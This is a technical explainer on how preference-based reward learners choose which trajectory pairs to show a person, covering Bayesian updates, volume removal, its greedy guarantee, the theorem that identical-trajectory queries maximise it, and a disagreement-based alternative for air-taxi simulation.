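# How a learner chooses which pair to show a human: volume removal, information gain and ensemble disagreement

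## Preference queries and how their answers update a reward estimate

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what to do by having a person compare examples of its behaviour. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives each behaviour a number, higher for better. Writing this function by hand is hard for a task like driving well. A person can instead demonstrate the task so that a program can infer the reward, but a robot arm with many joints is awkward to steer, and people's habits can differ from what they want the machine to do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Comparing two behaviours is easier for a person than producing a good one.

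In a preference query, the learner shows a person two trajectories, sometimes more, and asks which is better. A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of a car's positions and speeds together with the steering and braking that produced them. A short piece of a trajectory is called a segment.

*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and another that slows down. A person's choice between them conveys at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Singling out one reward function among a thousand therefore takes about ten answers, even if every answer is correct and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. In practice it takes more, because answers contain errors and questions split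 the candidates unevenly. Bıyık points out that a demonstration supplies an action for every state along the way, whereas a comparison supplies one choice after the person has watched both trajectories to the end. Researchers are interested in active selection because a learner that chooses its pairs well should need fewer answers than one that draws pairs at random, though how many fewer varies a good deal from task to task.

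### Features and weights

Most of the early methods assume a linear reward. A designer first picks features, which are numbers that summarise a trajectory. For a driving simulator, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other vehicles. Write φ(ξ) for the vector of features of a trajectory ξ. The reward is then

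R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ),

where the vector w holds the reward weights, one per feature. The features are known and w is not, so learning the reward means learning w. A feature may add up something over the time steps or describe the trajectory as a whole, like the greatest height that a thrown ball reaches.

A comparison of trajectories A and B depends only on the feature difference ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). Trajectory A has the higher reward exactly when w·ψ is positive.

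A linear reward keeps the computation small, because methods that track a whole distribution over rewards become infeasible as the number of parameters grows. It also restricts what the learner can represent, and good query selection cannot make up for a reward model that leaves out what the person cares about. Bıyık describes a robot playing a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score to the user. The trajectories that maximise a linear reward always land near the corners of the region the robot can reach, so the linear learner kept asking about shots to the edges. After 15 queries, a more flexible model predicted users' choices significantly better than the linear one.

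### One answer, worked through

People make mistakes, and they make more of them when two options are close. A choice model puts this into numbers: it gives the probability of each answer for a given reward. The usual one is logistic in the reward difference, also known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

If w·ψ is 0 the person picks at random. If it is 2, the person picks A with probability 0.88.

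The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights w, and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule. To get the updated distribution, called the posterior, it multiplies the probability of each w by the probability of the observed answer given w, then rescales so that the total is 1.

In a simple example, trajectories have two features, speed and clearance from the next car, and only two weight vectors are possible. The first, w₁ = (1, 0), puts weight only on speed, and the second, w₂ = (0, 1), only on clearance. Each has prior probability 0.5. Trajectory A is fast and close to the next car, with features (3, 1). Trajectory B is slower and leaves more room, with features (1, 2). The feature difference, A minus B, is ψ = (2, −1).

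| Candidate | w·ψ | P(A preferred) | Posterior if the answer is A | Posterior if the answer is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, speed only | 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| w₂, clearance only | −1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

The entry 0.77 is 0.5 × 0.88 divided by (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27). One answer has moved the odds on w₁ from even to a little over three to one. A second answer of the same kind, if independent of the first once w is fixed, would multiply the odds by the same factor and raise the probability of w₁ to 0.91. Bayesian learners of this type assume this independence, which is doubtful if the same person sees the same pair twice.

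How far an answer moves the posterior depends on how much noise the designer assumes. Bıyık multiplies the reward by a rationality coefficient β, which is 1 in the table. With β = 5, the same answer would raise w₁ to 0.99, and with β = 0.1, only to 0.54. The designer has to set or estimate β, and if it is too high, a single mistaken answer makes the learner overconfident.

If A instead has features (3, 3) and B has features (1, 1), A is better on both features. Both candidate weight vectors then give w·ψ = 2 and predict A with probability 0.88. The posterior stays at 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the person answers, so the learner gains nothing from the person's effort. Active selection is meant to avoid this waste.

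Real problems have a continuum of candidate weights. Since w and any positive multiple of w rank trajectories identically, Bıyık and Sadigh confine w to vectors of length at most 1. Length still matters a little under the logistic model, because a longer w makes the predicted answers more certain. The posterior has no convenient formula, so they represent it by 1,000 weight vectors drawn with a Metropolis algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. To speed up the sampling, they replace the logistic curve with the simpler min(1, exp(w·ψ)) for the probability of answer A. In the example above, this approximation would give w₁ a posterior of 0.73 instead of the logistic model's 0.77.

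### Scoring the candidates

To choose between pairs, a learner needs a score for each of them. The score is a selection objective, which many papers call an acquisition function, and the learner asks the query that scores highest. Most selection objectives measure uncertainty in some way, and the standard measure is entropy. For a set of possibilities with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

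in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0.

In the speed-or-clearance example, the entropy over the two candidates starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.78 after answer A or 0.58 after answer B. Weighting these by the probability of each answer (0.57 and 0.43) gives an average of 0.70, so the learner can expect to gain 0.30 bits. Before the person responds, the entropy of the answer itself is 0.98 bits, close to the maximum, but most of that uncertainty is noise in the person's choice and has no bearing on w. For the second pair, the answer has an entropy of 0.53 bits but the expected gain is zero. An answer that is hard to predict is therefore not necessarily informative, and the main selection objectives (volume removal, information gain and disagreement within an ensemble of reward models) differ in how they handle this.

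A learner can synthesise a query or pick one from a pool of pairs that it generated beforehand. To synthesise a query, it runs a numerical optimiser over the contents of the pair. For driving, these are the starting state, the actions of the other car, and the two sequences of controls that produce A and B. For their pool, Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs, computed ψ once for each, and used the same pairs in every experiment.

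Synthesis can find pairs that a pool does not contain, but the optimiser may settle on a poor solution when the objective has many local peaks. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that this is why the synthesising learner did badly on two of their tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball. Searching a pool avoids that problem, but the search time grows in proportion to the pool's size, and the learner can do no better than the best pair in the pool. A pool also has an advantage for physical robots, because it can be built from trajectories that the robot has already executed, which are certain to be physically possible.

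The learner almost always chooses queries greedily. It scores each candidate by its effect on the next posterior, asks the best one, updates, and repeats. Ideally it would plan the whole sequence, but the plan would have to specify a next query for every possible history of answers. For ten two-way queries, that means 1,023 choices, each from the full set of candidates. Finding the optimal sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable as the problem grows. Bıyık and Sadigh credit this result to Nir Ailon's 2012 work on ranking from pairwise preferences. A greedy learner passes over any query that scores poorly by itself but would make an excellent follow-up possible. For some objectives, the returns from additional queries diminish in a regular way, which limits how much the greedy choice can lose.

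### Measuring how close the estimate is

Nobody can look up the true weights of a person. Researchers therefore run most comparisons of selection objectives with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward, with or without errors. They can then compare the estimate with the truth. Bıyık and Sadigh do so with the alignment metric, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

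m = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖),

where ŵ is the mean of the posterior. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If w₁ is the truth in the example, m is 0.71 before any answer and 0.96 after the answer A. After a mistaken answer B it drops to 0.16.

The alignment metric ignores the length of the vectors, which suits a problem where only the ranking of trajectories matters. It also ignores how spread out the posterior is around its mean. It penalizes an error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies between trajectories as much as an error in the weight of one that decides every comparison, so a gain in alignment may not bring an equal improvement in the behaviour that the learned reward produces.

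### Precursors before 2017

Before the linear-reward methods took their present form, several groups had studied how to choose what to show the person. Most of them aimed for good behaviour and used the reward estimate as a means to it.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had an expert compare each new trajectory with the best one so far. They chose the next policy, a rule that maps states to actions, by the expected utility of the better of the two trajectories, averaged over all the weights consistent with earlier answers. They approximated this average because they could not compute it exactly. On two benchmarks with simulated experts, an underpowered car on a hill and drug dosing for a model of cancer, their method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a full expert demonstration, after 15 iterations, or about 15 bits of feedback. Its advantage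 over random selection was less certain, because in a separate artificial test random selection caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, kept a posterior over policies instead of rewards and showed a simulated expert pairs of short trajectories from a common starting state. One of their rules selected pairs from two plausible policies whose trajectories differed strongly, and the other selected the pair whose answer would change the posterior most on average. On the hill-climbing car task, random selection needed more than 500 queries to match the results of 50 queries chosen by the second rule. Many policies for that task behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart. On a swinging two-link robot and a bicycle, active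 selection did only slightly better than random. For the robot, random selection identified the target policy after only 25 queries, which left little room for improvement.

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) asked for numerical ratings instead of comparisons, arguing that a ranking of two executions yields a single bit. They cited a review by the psychologist George Miller that put human capacity for judging one-dimensional stimuli between 1.6 and 3.9 bits. Their rules selected executions likely to earn a high reward, and the robot requested a rating only if the model's uncertainty was large relative to the estimated noise in the ratings. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) added their own rule, expected policy divergence. In the 2014 experiments, a real robot hand learned to grasp a weighted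 box in each of three trials, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings respectively. The last trial took more ratings because a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find another grip.

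## Volume removal: learning driving preferences

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tried to learn the reward weights themselves, unlike most of the earlier work. They wanted a car to learn how its owner would like it to drive. They pointed out that a learned reward depends heavily on the situations in the training data. Some informative situations, such as a choice between two bad outcomes in traffic, rarely appear in recorded driving. A learner that constructs its own questions can present these situations in simulation.

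A driving query consists of a starting state and two sequences of controls, all of which are continuous. Most earlier active methods searched a fixed or sampled list of candidates. Sadigh and colleagues suspected that a list would cover too little of such a large space, so their learner synthesises each query from scratch, looking for the one that will remove the most volume from the set of plausible rewards.

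### Cutting the space of weights

Suppose first that people never make mistakes. The learner starts with every weight vector of length at most 1 equally likely, so its candidates fill a ball (a disc if there are only two features). The person's answer reveals the sign of w·ψ. The weights with w·ψ = 0 form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that passes through the centre at right angles to ψ. Either answer lets the learner discard all the candidates on one side of this hyperplane.

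With two features, the first line passes through the centre of the disc and halves it whatever its direction, so any pair of trajectories with different features makes an equally good first question. The best second line is at right angles to the first and halves the remaining semicircle. If the second line nearly coincides with the first, it cuts off only a sliver, and the answer will most likely remove only that sliver. From then on, the best line bisects the remaining wedge, whose angle shrinks from 90 degrees to 45, then 22.5, and so on. After ten perfect cuts in total, the wedge is about a third of a degree wide.

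Splitting the remaining region in half removes the most on average. If a line divides the region into 90% and 10%, the true weights lie in the larger part with probability 0.9, and in that case the answer removes only 10%. On average, the learner removes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the region, compared with 50% for an even split.

Random questions become less informative as learning proceeds. Once the wedge has narrowed to 22.5 degrees, a line in a random direction passes through it with probability 22.5/180, or one in eight, and in the other seven cases the learner could have predicted the answer. The advantage of active selection should therefore grow with the number of answers, at least as long as the answers are accurate.

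Volume is an imperfect measure of accuracy when there are more features, because a small region can still be long in some directions. Suppose that a reward has five weights and the first five answers each reveal the sign of one weight. Each answer halves the remaining volume, so only 1/32 of the ball is left. But a vector with almost all its weight on speed and another with almost all its weight on staying in lane can both lie in that region, nearly at right angles to each other.

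### When answers contain errors

With noisy answers, the learner can make some candidates less probable but cannot rule any out. The answer I is +1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B. As before, the learner multiplies the density at each w by P(I | w), the probability of the answer under the choice model, which is logistic in I w·ψ. Volume removal skips the rescaling that normally follows and measures how much the volume, the integral of the unnormalised density over all w, has shrunk. If the volume was 1 before the question, it is E[P(I | w)] after the answer, where E is the average over the distribution of w before the answer, so the answer has removed E[1 − P(I | w)].

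The learner does not know in advance which answer it will get, so it scores each query by the less favourable one:

max over ψ in F of min { E[1 − P(I = +1 | w)], E[1 − P(I = −1 | w)] }.

F is the set of feature differences that feasible pairs of trajectories can produce. In a feasible pair, both trajectories obey the car's dynamics and have the same starting state and the same behaviour by the other car.

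In the speed-or-clearance example of the previous section, the learner gave answer A a probability of 0.57 and answer B 0.43. Answer A would remove 0.43 of the volume and answer B 0.57, so the query scores 0.43. In the second pair of that example, trajectory A was better on both features, and the query scores only 0.12 because the person will very probably choose A and that answer removes little.

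As in this example, the volume that one answer removes always equals the predicted probability of the other answer. The objective is therefore the probability of the less likely answer, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the learner considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık and Sadigh compare it to uncertainty sampling, an older method that asks about whatever the current model is least able to predict. It has the same weakness, since a pair of identical trajectories also scores 0.5.

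### Sampling the weights and building the query

From M samples of the weights, w₁, …, w_M, Sadigh and colleagues estimate the removed volume as

(1/M) Σᵢ (1 − P(I | wᵢ)).

Algorithms exist for computing such volumes directly, but the sample average has the advantage of being differentiable in ψ, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the query would change its score.

The learner draws the samples with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights. At each step it proposes a nearby point and moves there if the density is higher. If the density is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability. Because the algorithm uses only ratios of densities, the density doesn't need to be rescaled to integrate to 1. The adaptive version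 adjusts its proposals based on the points it has already visited.

This works well because the distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. It therefore has no separate peaks where the walk could get stuck. The uniform prior on the ball and the likelihood of each answer are both log-concave, and multiplying log-concave functions gives another log-concave function.

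The walk should start at the mode, the point of highest density. Finding the mode under the logistic model requires a separate optimisation after every answer. Sadigh and colleagues avoid this with the simpler likelihood from the previous section:

f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ)).

| I w·ψ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic likelihood | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Approximation | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

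Candidates that agree with the answer keep their full density, and those that disagree lose more density the stronger the disagreement. At w = 0 the function equals 1 for every query and answer, so the product of all the factors always has a maximum there. The walk can therefore start at the origin without any search.

The approximation gives the same value to a candidate that barely agrees with an answer as to one that agrees strongly. Its values for the two possible answers also add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities. If a learner used this function in the objective as well as in the sampling, a pair of identical trajectories would remove no volume, whereas under the logistic model it removes half.

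Once the learner has its samples, it can build the query. The score depends on ψ, ψ depends on the two trajectories, and the trajectories depend on the starting state and the controls through the dynamics of the cars. Each of these links is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the direction in which to adjust each part of the query. For the search, Bıyık and Sadigh suggest a quasi-Newton method, which follows the gradient and estimates the objective's curvature from successive gradients instead of computing second derivatives. The person has to wait while the learner draws its samples and searches for the next pair, and this delay later prompted work on choosing several queries at once.

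### What a greedy learner can guarantee

Volume removal chooses its queries greedily, and Sadigh and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can fall short of the best adaptive strategy for the whole sequence of queries. If the best strategy removes a certain volume in k queries, the greedy learner removes, in expectation, at least 1 − ε times that volume in k ln(1/ε) queries. For ε = 0.1, the logarithm is about 2.3, so about 23 greedy queries are expected to remove at least 90% of the volume that the best strategy removes in ten. With the same number of queries as the best strategy, the greedy learner is expected to remove at least about 63% as much volume.

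The proof relies on diminishing returns. In the disc, a line removes half the area if the learner asks that question first. If the same question comes after a cut at right angles to it, the line removes half of what is left, which is a quarter of the original disc. Functions with diminishing returns are called submodular, or adaptive submodular if each choice may depend on earlier results. Relative to what remains, the second cut removes as large a share as the first, so the returns diminish only if the density is not rescaled and removal is measured against the original volume.

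The bound then follows from tracking the shortfall, which is the volume that the ideal plan removes in k queries minus the volume that the greedy learner has removed so far. If the learner switched to the ideal plan now and carried out all k of its queries, it would make up at least the shortfall. Because queries have diminishing returns, this is possible only if some query available now is expected to remove at least 1/k of the shortfall. The greedy learner picks a query at least that good, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, and after l steps at most exp(−l/k) of the initial shortfall is left.

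The general theorem covers learners that maximise the expected volume removed, whereas this learner maximises the smaller of two volumes. If p is the predicted probability of answer A, the expected volume is 2p(1 − p) and the smaller volume is min(p, 1 − p). Both rise as p approaches 0.5 from either side, so they rank all queries identically, provided the two answer probabilities add up to 1, as they do under the logistic model.

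The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The learner updates with the logistic likelihood.
- People's errors follow the same logistic model.
- Sampling the weights and searching for the query introduce no error.

The working algorithm departs from the first condition because it substitutes the simpler function, and from the third because it uses a finite sample and a search that can settle on a local peak. The second condition is an assumption about people that the method does not check. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make strict claims about convergence in general. Even a perfect search might remove very little volume if the feasible trajectories offer no good questions.

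The guarantee is also weaker than the 90% figure may suggest. If every query could halve the volume, the ideal plan would remove more than 90% of it in four queries and 99.9% in ten. The greedy learner is guaranteed to remove only about 90% in 23 queries, though in practice it may do far better. The theorem covers only the volume removed relative to an ideal plan. It doesn't give a number of answers after which the estimated weights are close to the true ones, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

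### The driving simulation

The main experiment used a simulated road with two cars. In each query, both options started from the same state and the other car behaved identically in both, while the user's car took one of two paths over five time steps. The reward had five features:

- closeness to the edges of the road, which falls off as exp(−c d²) with the distance d
- a similar term for closeness to the boundaries of the lane
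- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading lines up with the road
- closeness to the other car, in the form of a Gaussian bump stretched along that car's heading

A simulated teacher that knew the true weights answered the questions. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) measured progress by taking the cosine of the angle between the true weights and each w, then averaging over the learner's distribution. The alignment metric of the previous section instead averages the weight vectors first and then takes one cosine. If the distribution consists of two equally likely vectors, 60 degrees to either side of the truth, the alignment metric is at its maximum of 1, while the averaged cosine is 0.5. The averaged cosine therefore also reflects how certain the learner is. It starts at 0 because the prior is symmetric.

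Sadigh and colleagues compared the volume-removing learner with two other learners. The first, which they call non-active, drew a driving situation at random, drew two weight vectors from its current distribution, and computed the best trajectory for each. Earlier answers shaped that distribution and therefore influenced the questions. They considered totally random trajectories too weak a baseline. The second learner also used volume removal but searched a sampled set of queries instead of synthesising new ones.

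Volume removal with synthesis came closer to the true weights than either. Paired t-tests gave t = 122.4 against the non-active learner and t = 35.4 against the learner with the sampled set, both with 1,999 degrees of freedom and p < 0.0001. With 2,000 paired measurements, the average gap was about 2.7 standard deviations in the first comparison and 0.8 in the second, so choosing actively made a clearer difference than synthesising. The p-values probably overstate the certainty. Sadigh and colleagues measured progress at every iteration and show results after as many as 200, so many of the 2,000 pairs are likely to be successive readings from the same runs, which are not independent. The tests also don't measure how many fewer questions a user would have to answer.

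After 200 comparisons, which would be a lot to ask of a car's owner, the distribution had concentrated near the true values of all five weights. The learned weights strongly favored keeping the heading and slightly favored keeping up speed.

Sadigh and colleagues also tested learners that chose the feature difference ψ directly, without having to find two trajectories that produce it. All the learners did better overall. Active selection still helped, but synthesis no longer had an advantage over choosing from a discrete set. With five features, ψ has only five dimensions, so a sampled set covers them well, and choosing from that set can't get stuck at a local peak. Synthesis therefore helped in the driving task because the space of trajectories is hard to cover with samples. It may not help in tasks where the optimiser performs poorly, as it seems to have done with the spacecraft and the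 ball in the previous section.

### Ten questions to real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues then ran a usability study to test whether people could arrive at a reasonable reward function by answering the learner's questions. They did not compare volume removal with any other way of choosing questions, so the study provides no evidence about which works better.

Each participant answered 10 queries. The learner started from a reference distribution over the weights instead of the uniform prior, and updated it with the answers. Sadigh and colleagues then had the participants rate, on a seven-point scale, trajectories that were optimal for three sets of weights: the mean of the learned distribution, a slightly altered version of it, and a heavily altered version. The heavily altered weights were a basic check, and the slightly altered ones were a harder test because the learned weights could score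 higher only if small changes to them made the driving worse.

Participants preferred the driving from the learned weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study does not show that the method can adapt a car to an individual. Sadigh and colleagues attribute the similarity to the limits of their features and simulator. The reference distribution may also have contributed. If everyone's weights start from the same reasonable guess, ten answers may not move them far apart, and the guess may partly explain the good ratings. Asking participants to also rate driving from the reference weights alone could have separated the effect of the guess from the effect of learning.

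### Which later work kept volume removal

Volume removal was a standard choice for the next few years. When Bıyık and Sadigh began selecting queries in batches in 2018, they still used it to score individual queries. The guarantee carried over, but for batches of b queries the bound requires b times as many answers, because the proof counts only the volume removed by the best query in each batch. With batches of ten, the 23 queries of the earlier example become 230. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) also scores queries by the expected volume removed, and combines this score with a probability model that favours dissimilar items within a batch. One of its variants starts each batch with the query that removes the most volume, so the same guarantee applies.

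Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, doubted that comparisons alone could be efficient enough, however well a learner chose them, because the learner has to recover a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers. They added demonstrations as a second source of information.

The selection objective was also criticised because it favours questions whose answers are uncertain, and so often shows people two very similar trajectories. According to Bıyık and colleagues, this led Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer to propose an alternative based on a measure of disagreement. Wilde, Kulić and Smith aimed instead to find the best behaviour, whether or not the learner ends up with accurate weights. They chose queries by the regret between the candidate rewards behind the two trajectories, which is roughly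 the loss from acting on one reward when the other is right.

Information gain was the most influential replacement for volume removal in this line of work. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) introduced it because volume removal can produce queries that are uninformative or hard to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) repeats this criticism but still describes volume removal as state of the art. In 2022, Bıyık surveyed the objectives used in his thesis, citing five works for volume removal, including the 2017 paper, and seven for mutual information, which information gain measures.

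## Why volume removal can select identical trajectories

*Asking Easy Questions* supports its criticism of volume removal with a theorem showing that a trivial query, one whose options are all the same trajectory, gets the highest score any query can get. The answer to a trivial query can't depend on what the person wants, so it leaves the learner's posterior unchanged.

### The theorem and its proof

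For a query with K options, let P(i | w) be the probability that a person with reward weights w picks option i. The theorem assumes that these probabilities add up to 1 for every w. They do in the softmax model, the usual choice for more than two options, where each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, the softmax model is the logistic model.

Let pᵢ be the average of P(i | w) over the learner's current distribution, so that pᵢ is the predicted probability of answer i. That answer removes 1 − pᵢ of the volume. The expected volume removed is therefore

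Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

Because the pᵢ add up to 1,

Σ (pᵢ − 1/K)² = Σ pᵢ² − 1/K.

The left side cannot be negative, so Σ pᵢ² is at least 1/K, and no query can score more than 1 − 1/K. In a trivial query, all the options have the same reward whatever w is, so each P(i | w) is 1/K. Each pᵢ is then also 1/K, and the query gets the maximum score, which is 1/2 for two options and 2/3 for three.

The 2019 paper calls the trivial query "the" global solution. The later journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, calls it "a" global solution, which is more accurate because every query whose answers are equally likely on average shares the highest score.

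With two options and a uniform prior over the ball of weights, every possible first question gets the same volume removal score. For each w in the ball, −w is also in it, and the two predict opposite answers with equal confidence. The average probability of each answer is therefore 0.5 for any pair of trajectories, and a clear comparison scores no higher than a pair of identical trajectories.

### Two reasons why an answer can be unpredictable

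For two options, the score is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average predicted probability of answer A. Writing P for P(A | w), which varies with w, the score splits into two parts:

2p(1 − p) = 2 E[P(1 − P)] + 2 Var(P).

The first part is large if a person would choose almost at random, whatever their weights. The second part is large if different candidate weights predict different answers, and only then can the learner use the answer to tell which candidates are right. Volume removal adds the two, so a high score may reflect the person's indifference between the options or the learner's ignorance of the reward.

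The table shows this for the speed-or-clearance question from the first section, a pair of identical trajectories, and an ideal question for which half the candidates give answer A a probability of 1 and the other half give B a probability of 1.

| Query | p | Score | Part from the person's indifference | Part from disagreement between candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or clearance | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
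| Identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Certain but opposite answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A learner that maximised the score exactly would show the person the same trajectory twice instead of asking the speed-or-clearance question, which has an expected gain of 0.30 bits. *Asking Easy Questions* uses an example like the last two rows to show that volume removal scores the best possible question no higher than one the person would answer at random.

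That paper's proof differs slightly from the one above. It squares each P(i | w) before averaging over w, whereas the paper's formula for computing the score averages first and then squares. The bound of 1 − 1/K holds either way. But with two options, squaring first leaves only the indifference part of the score, so the ideal question in the last row would score zero. The tie in the paper's example therefore requires averaging first.

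### Removing volume without learning

Each answer to a trivial two-way query multiplies the unnormalised density by 1/2 at every w. After n such answers, the total mass is 2⁻ⁿ of its original value, so ten answers remove more than 99.9% of the volume. Rescaling the density to integrate to 1 gives back the learner's original distribution.

Ten two-way answers can come in 1,024 different sequences. Applying the proof's argument to whole sequences, with K = 1,024, shows that the expected remaining mass is at least 1/1,024 under any strategy. A learner that repeatedly asked the same trivial question would reach this minimum, matching the best adaptive strategy by the volume measure while learning nothing. It would also more than satisfy the guarantee that Sadigh and colleagues proved for greedy volume removal. The journal version acknowledges that this guarantee is not very informative about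 learning, because it refers to the unnormalised distribution.

### Questions that are hard to answer

A trivial query is hard to answer, even though no answer is wrong, because a person has no basis for choosing between two identical options. Nearly identical pairs cause the same difficulty, and a learner is more likely to come across them.

*Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for plates. The robot considers every preferred speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely. To split this range in half, it could ask whether the person would rather see it move at 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A perfectly reliable answer would rule out half the range, but people can't tell the two speeds apart.

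Suppose that the reward falls by 1 for every m/s between the robot's speed and the speed the person prefers, and that choices follow the logistic model. The rewards of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s never differ by more than 0.2. Even a person who prefers 2 m/s would choose 4.9 with a probability of only 0.55, and the expected information gain is less than 0.01 bits. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 m/s would also divide the range at 5 m/s, but the person who prefers 2 m/s would choose the slower option with probability 0.99, and the expected gain is about 0.74 bits. Both questions have a volume removal score of exactly 0.5.

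Two trajectories can also look different and be hard to choose between. If they have equal features, comparing them is as useless to the learner as comparing two copies of one trajectory. Trajectories with different features can still nearly tie if one's advantage in speed is offset by its smaller clearance.

### Which versions of the method fail

The proof depends on the answer probabilities adding up to 1. The previous section's substitute for the logistic likelihood, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), gives values that don't add up to 1. A learner that scored queries with those values would give a trivial query 0, the lowest possible score.

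The substitute also separates the two questions about speed:

| Query | Score with the logistic likelihood | Score with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Identical speeds | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 m/s | 0.50 | 0.45 |

It therefore matters which function the early learners used in their scores. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) define the objective with the logistic likelihood, which their guarantee requires, but later use the same symbol for the substitute, so a programmer following their algorithm could use either function. Bıyık and Sadigh and Palan and colleagues leave the same ambiguity by writing their objectives in terms of a general answer probability.

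The theorem applies to volume removal as Sadigh and colleagues defined and analysed it, and to its extension to K options with a softmax, but not to a two-option learner that scores queries with the substitute. Adding "About Equal" as a third answer also stops the trivial query from being a maximum. The experiments in *Asking Easy Questions* use normalised answer probabilities to score queries, so their results for volume removal may not carry over to a program that used the substitute.

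### Why the method worked anyway

Volume removal had produced good results in several papers before anyone published the theorem. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes these results to the non-convexity of the optimisation problem. A numerical search often stops at a local maximum, where the pair of trajectories may be more informative than the trivial query even if it scores lower.

Ties in the score probably also help the learner avoid trivial queries. When it can vary its queries continuously, many pairs of clearly different trajectories make the two answers equally likely, so a trivial query would not score any higher. A search that starts from two different trajectories can reach one of these pairs and stop there. If some of the early programs used the substitute likelihood in their scores, those scores did not favor trivial queries.

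A learner that scores every pair in a pool and takes the best does not stop at local peaks, so they cannot keep it from choosing nearly identical trajectories. A pool of randomly generated pairs is unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but it will contain pairs with almost equal features. These score close to 0.5 at every stage of learning, while a pair with very different features does so only if it splits the current distribution evenly. The main simulations in *Asking Easy Questions* used a pool of 500,000 random pairs. In an appendix, the researchers repeated three of the four tasks with a continuous search. Volume removal still learned more slowly than information gain, so any help from local peaks was not enough to close the gap.

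Related papers had treated non-convexity as a weakness. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that it had hurt their results on two tasks, and Palan and colleagues argued that it can lead to queries in which neither trajectory reveals much about the reward. Non-convexity could be a weakness and still help, since a query at a local peak may be a poor question but more informative than a trivial one. None of these papers reports how informative the queries at local peaks were.

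### Building queries from rewards that differ

*Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) builds each query from two candidate rewards that are far apart, which makes near-identical options less likely. The aim was to simulate how air taxis will fly so that engineers can test collision-avoidance systems. No air taxis were in service to supply flight data, so an expert answered each query by picking the more realistic of two sets of simulated landings.

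Their learner draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and looks for the two that maximise

p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where p is an estimate of the posterior density and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours weights that fit the answers so far, and the second favours weights that are far apart. For each of the two vectors, the learner computes the policy that earns the most reward, then simulates landings under both policies from the same starting states. If one of the two vectors is right, the expert should tend to prefer the landings that go with it.

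Katz and colleagues objected that volume removal does nothing to favor realistic trajectories, and they didn't want to waste an expert's time on flights that never land. In their method, every policy is optimal for a reward that includes a large fixed bonus for landing. They did not give avoiding similar trajectories as a motive, though Bıyık and colleagues later attributed it to them. Their paper also predates the theorem, since *Asking Easy Questions* cites it.

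They tested the method with a simulated expert and three unknown weights: penalties for jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), for acceleration, and for speed near the ground. With a small μ, the learner did badly, probably because the two weight vectors were too close together to make an informative query. Performance improved as μ rose to about 500, then levelled off. Each curve averages only five trials, but the pattern supports the idea that the options should differ. The best μ probably varies between problems and stages of learning, because densities rise and distances shrink as the posterior narrows.

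With μ set to 500, the estimate converged after about 40 queries, or roughly 15 minutes of an expert's time. It approached the true weights faster than a method that looks for a pair of samples whose perpendicular bisector splits the remaining samples evenly. The researchers did not compare it with volume removal.

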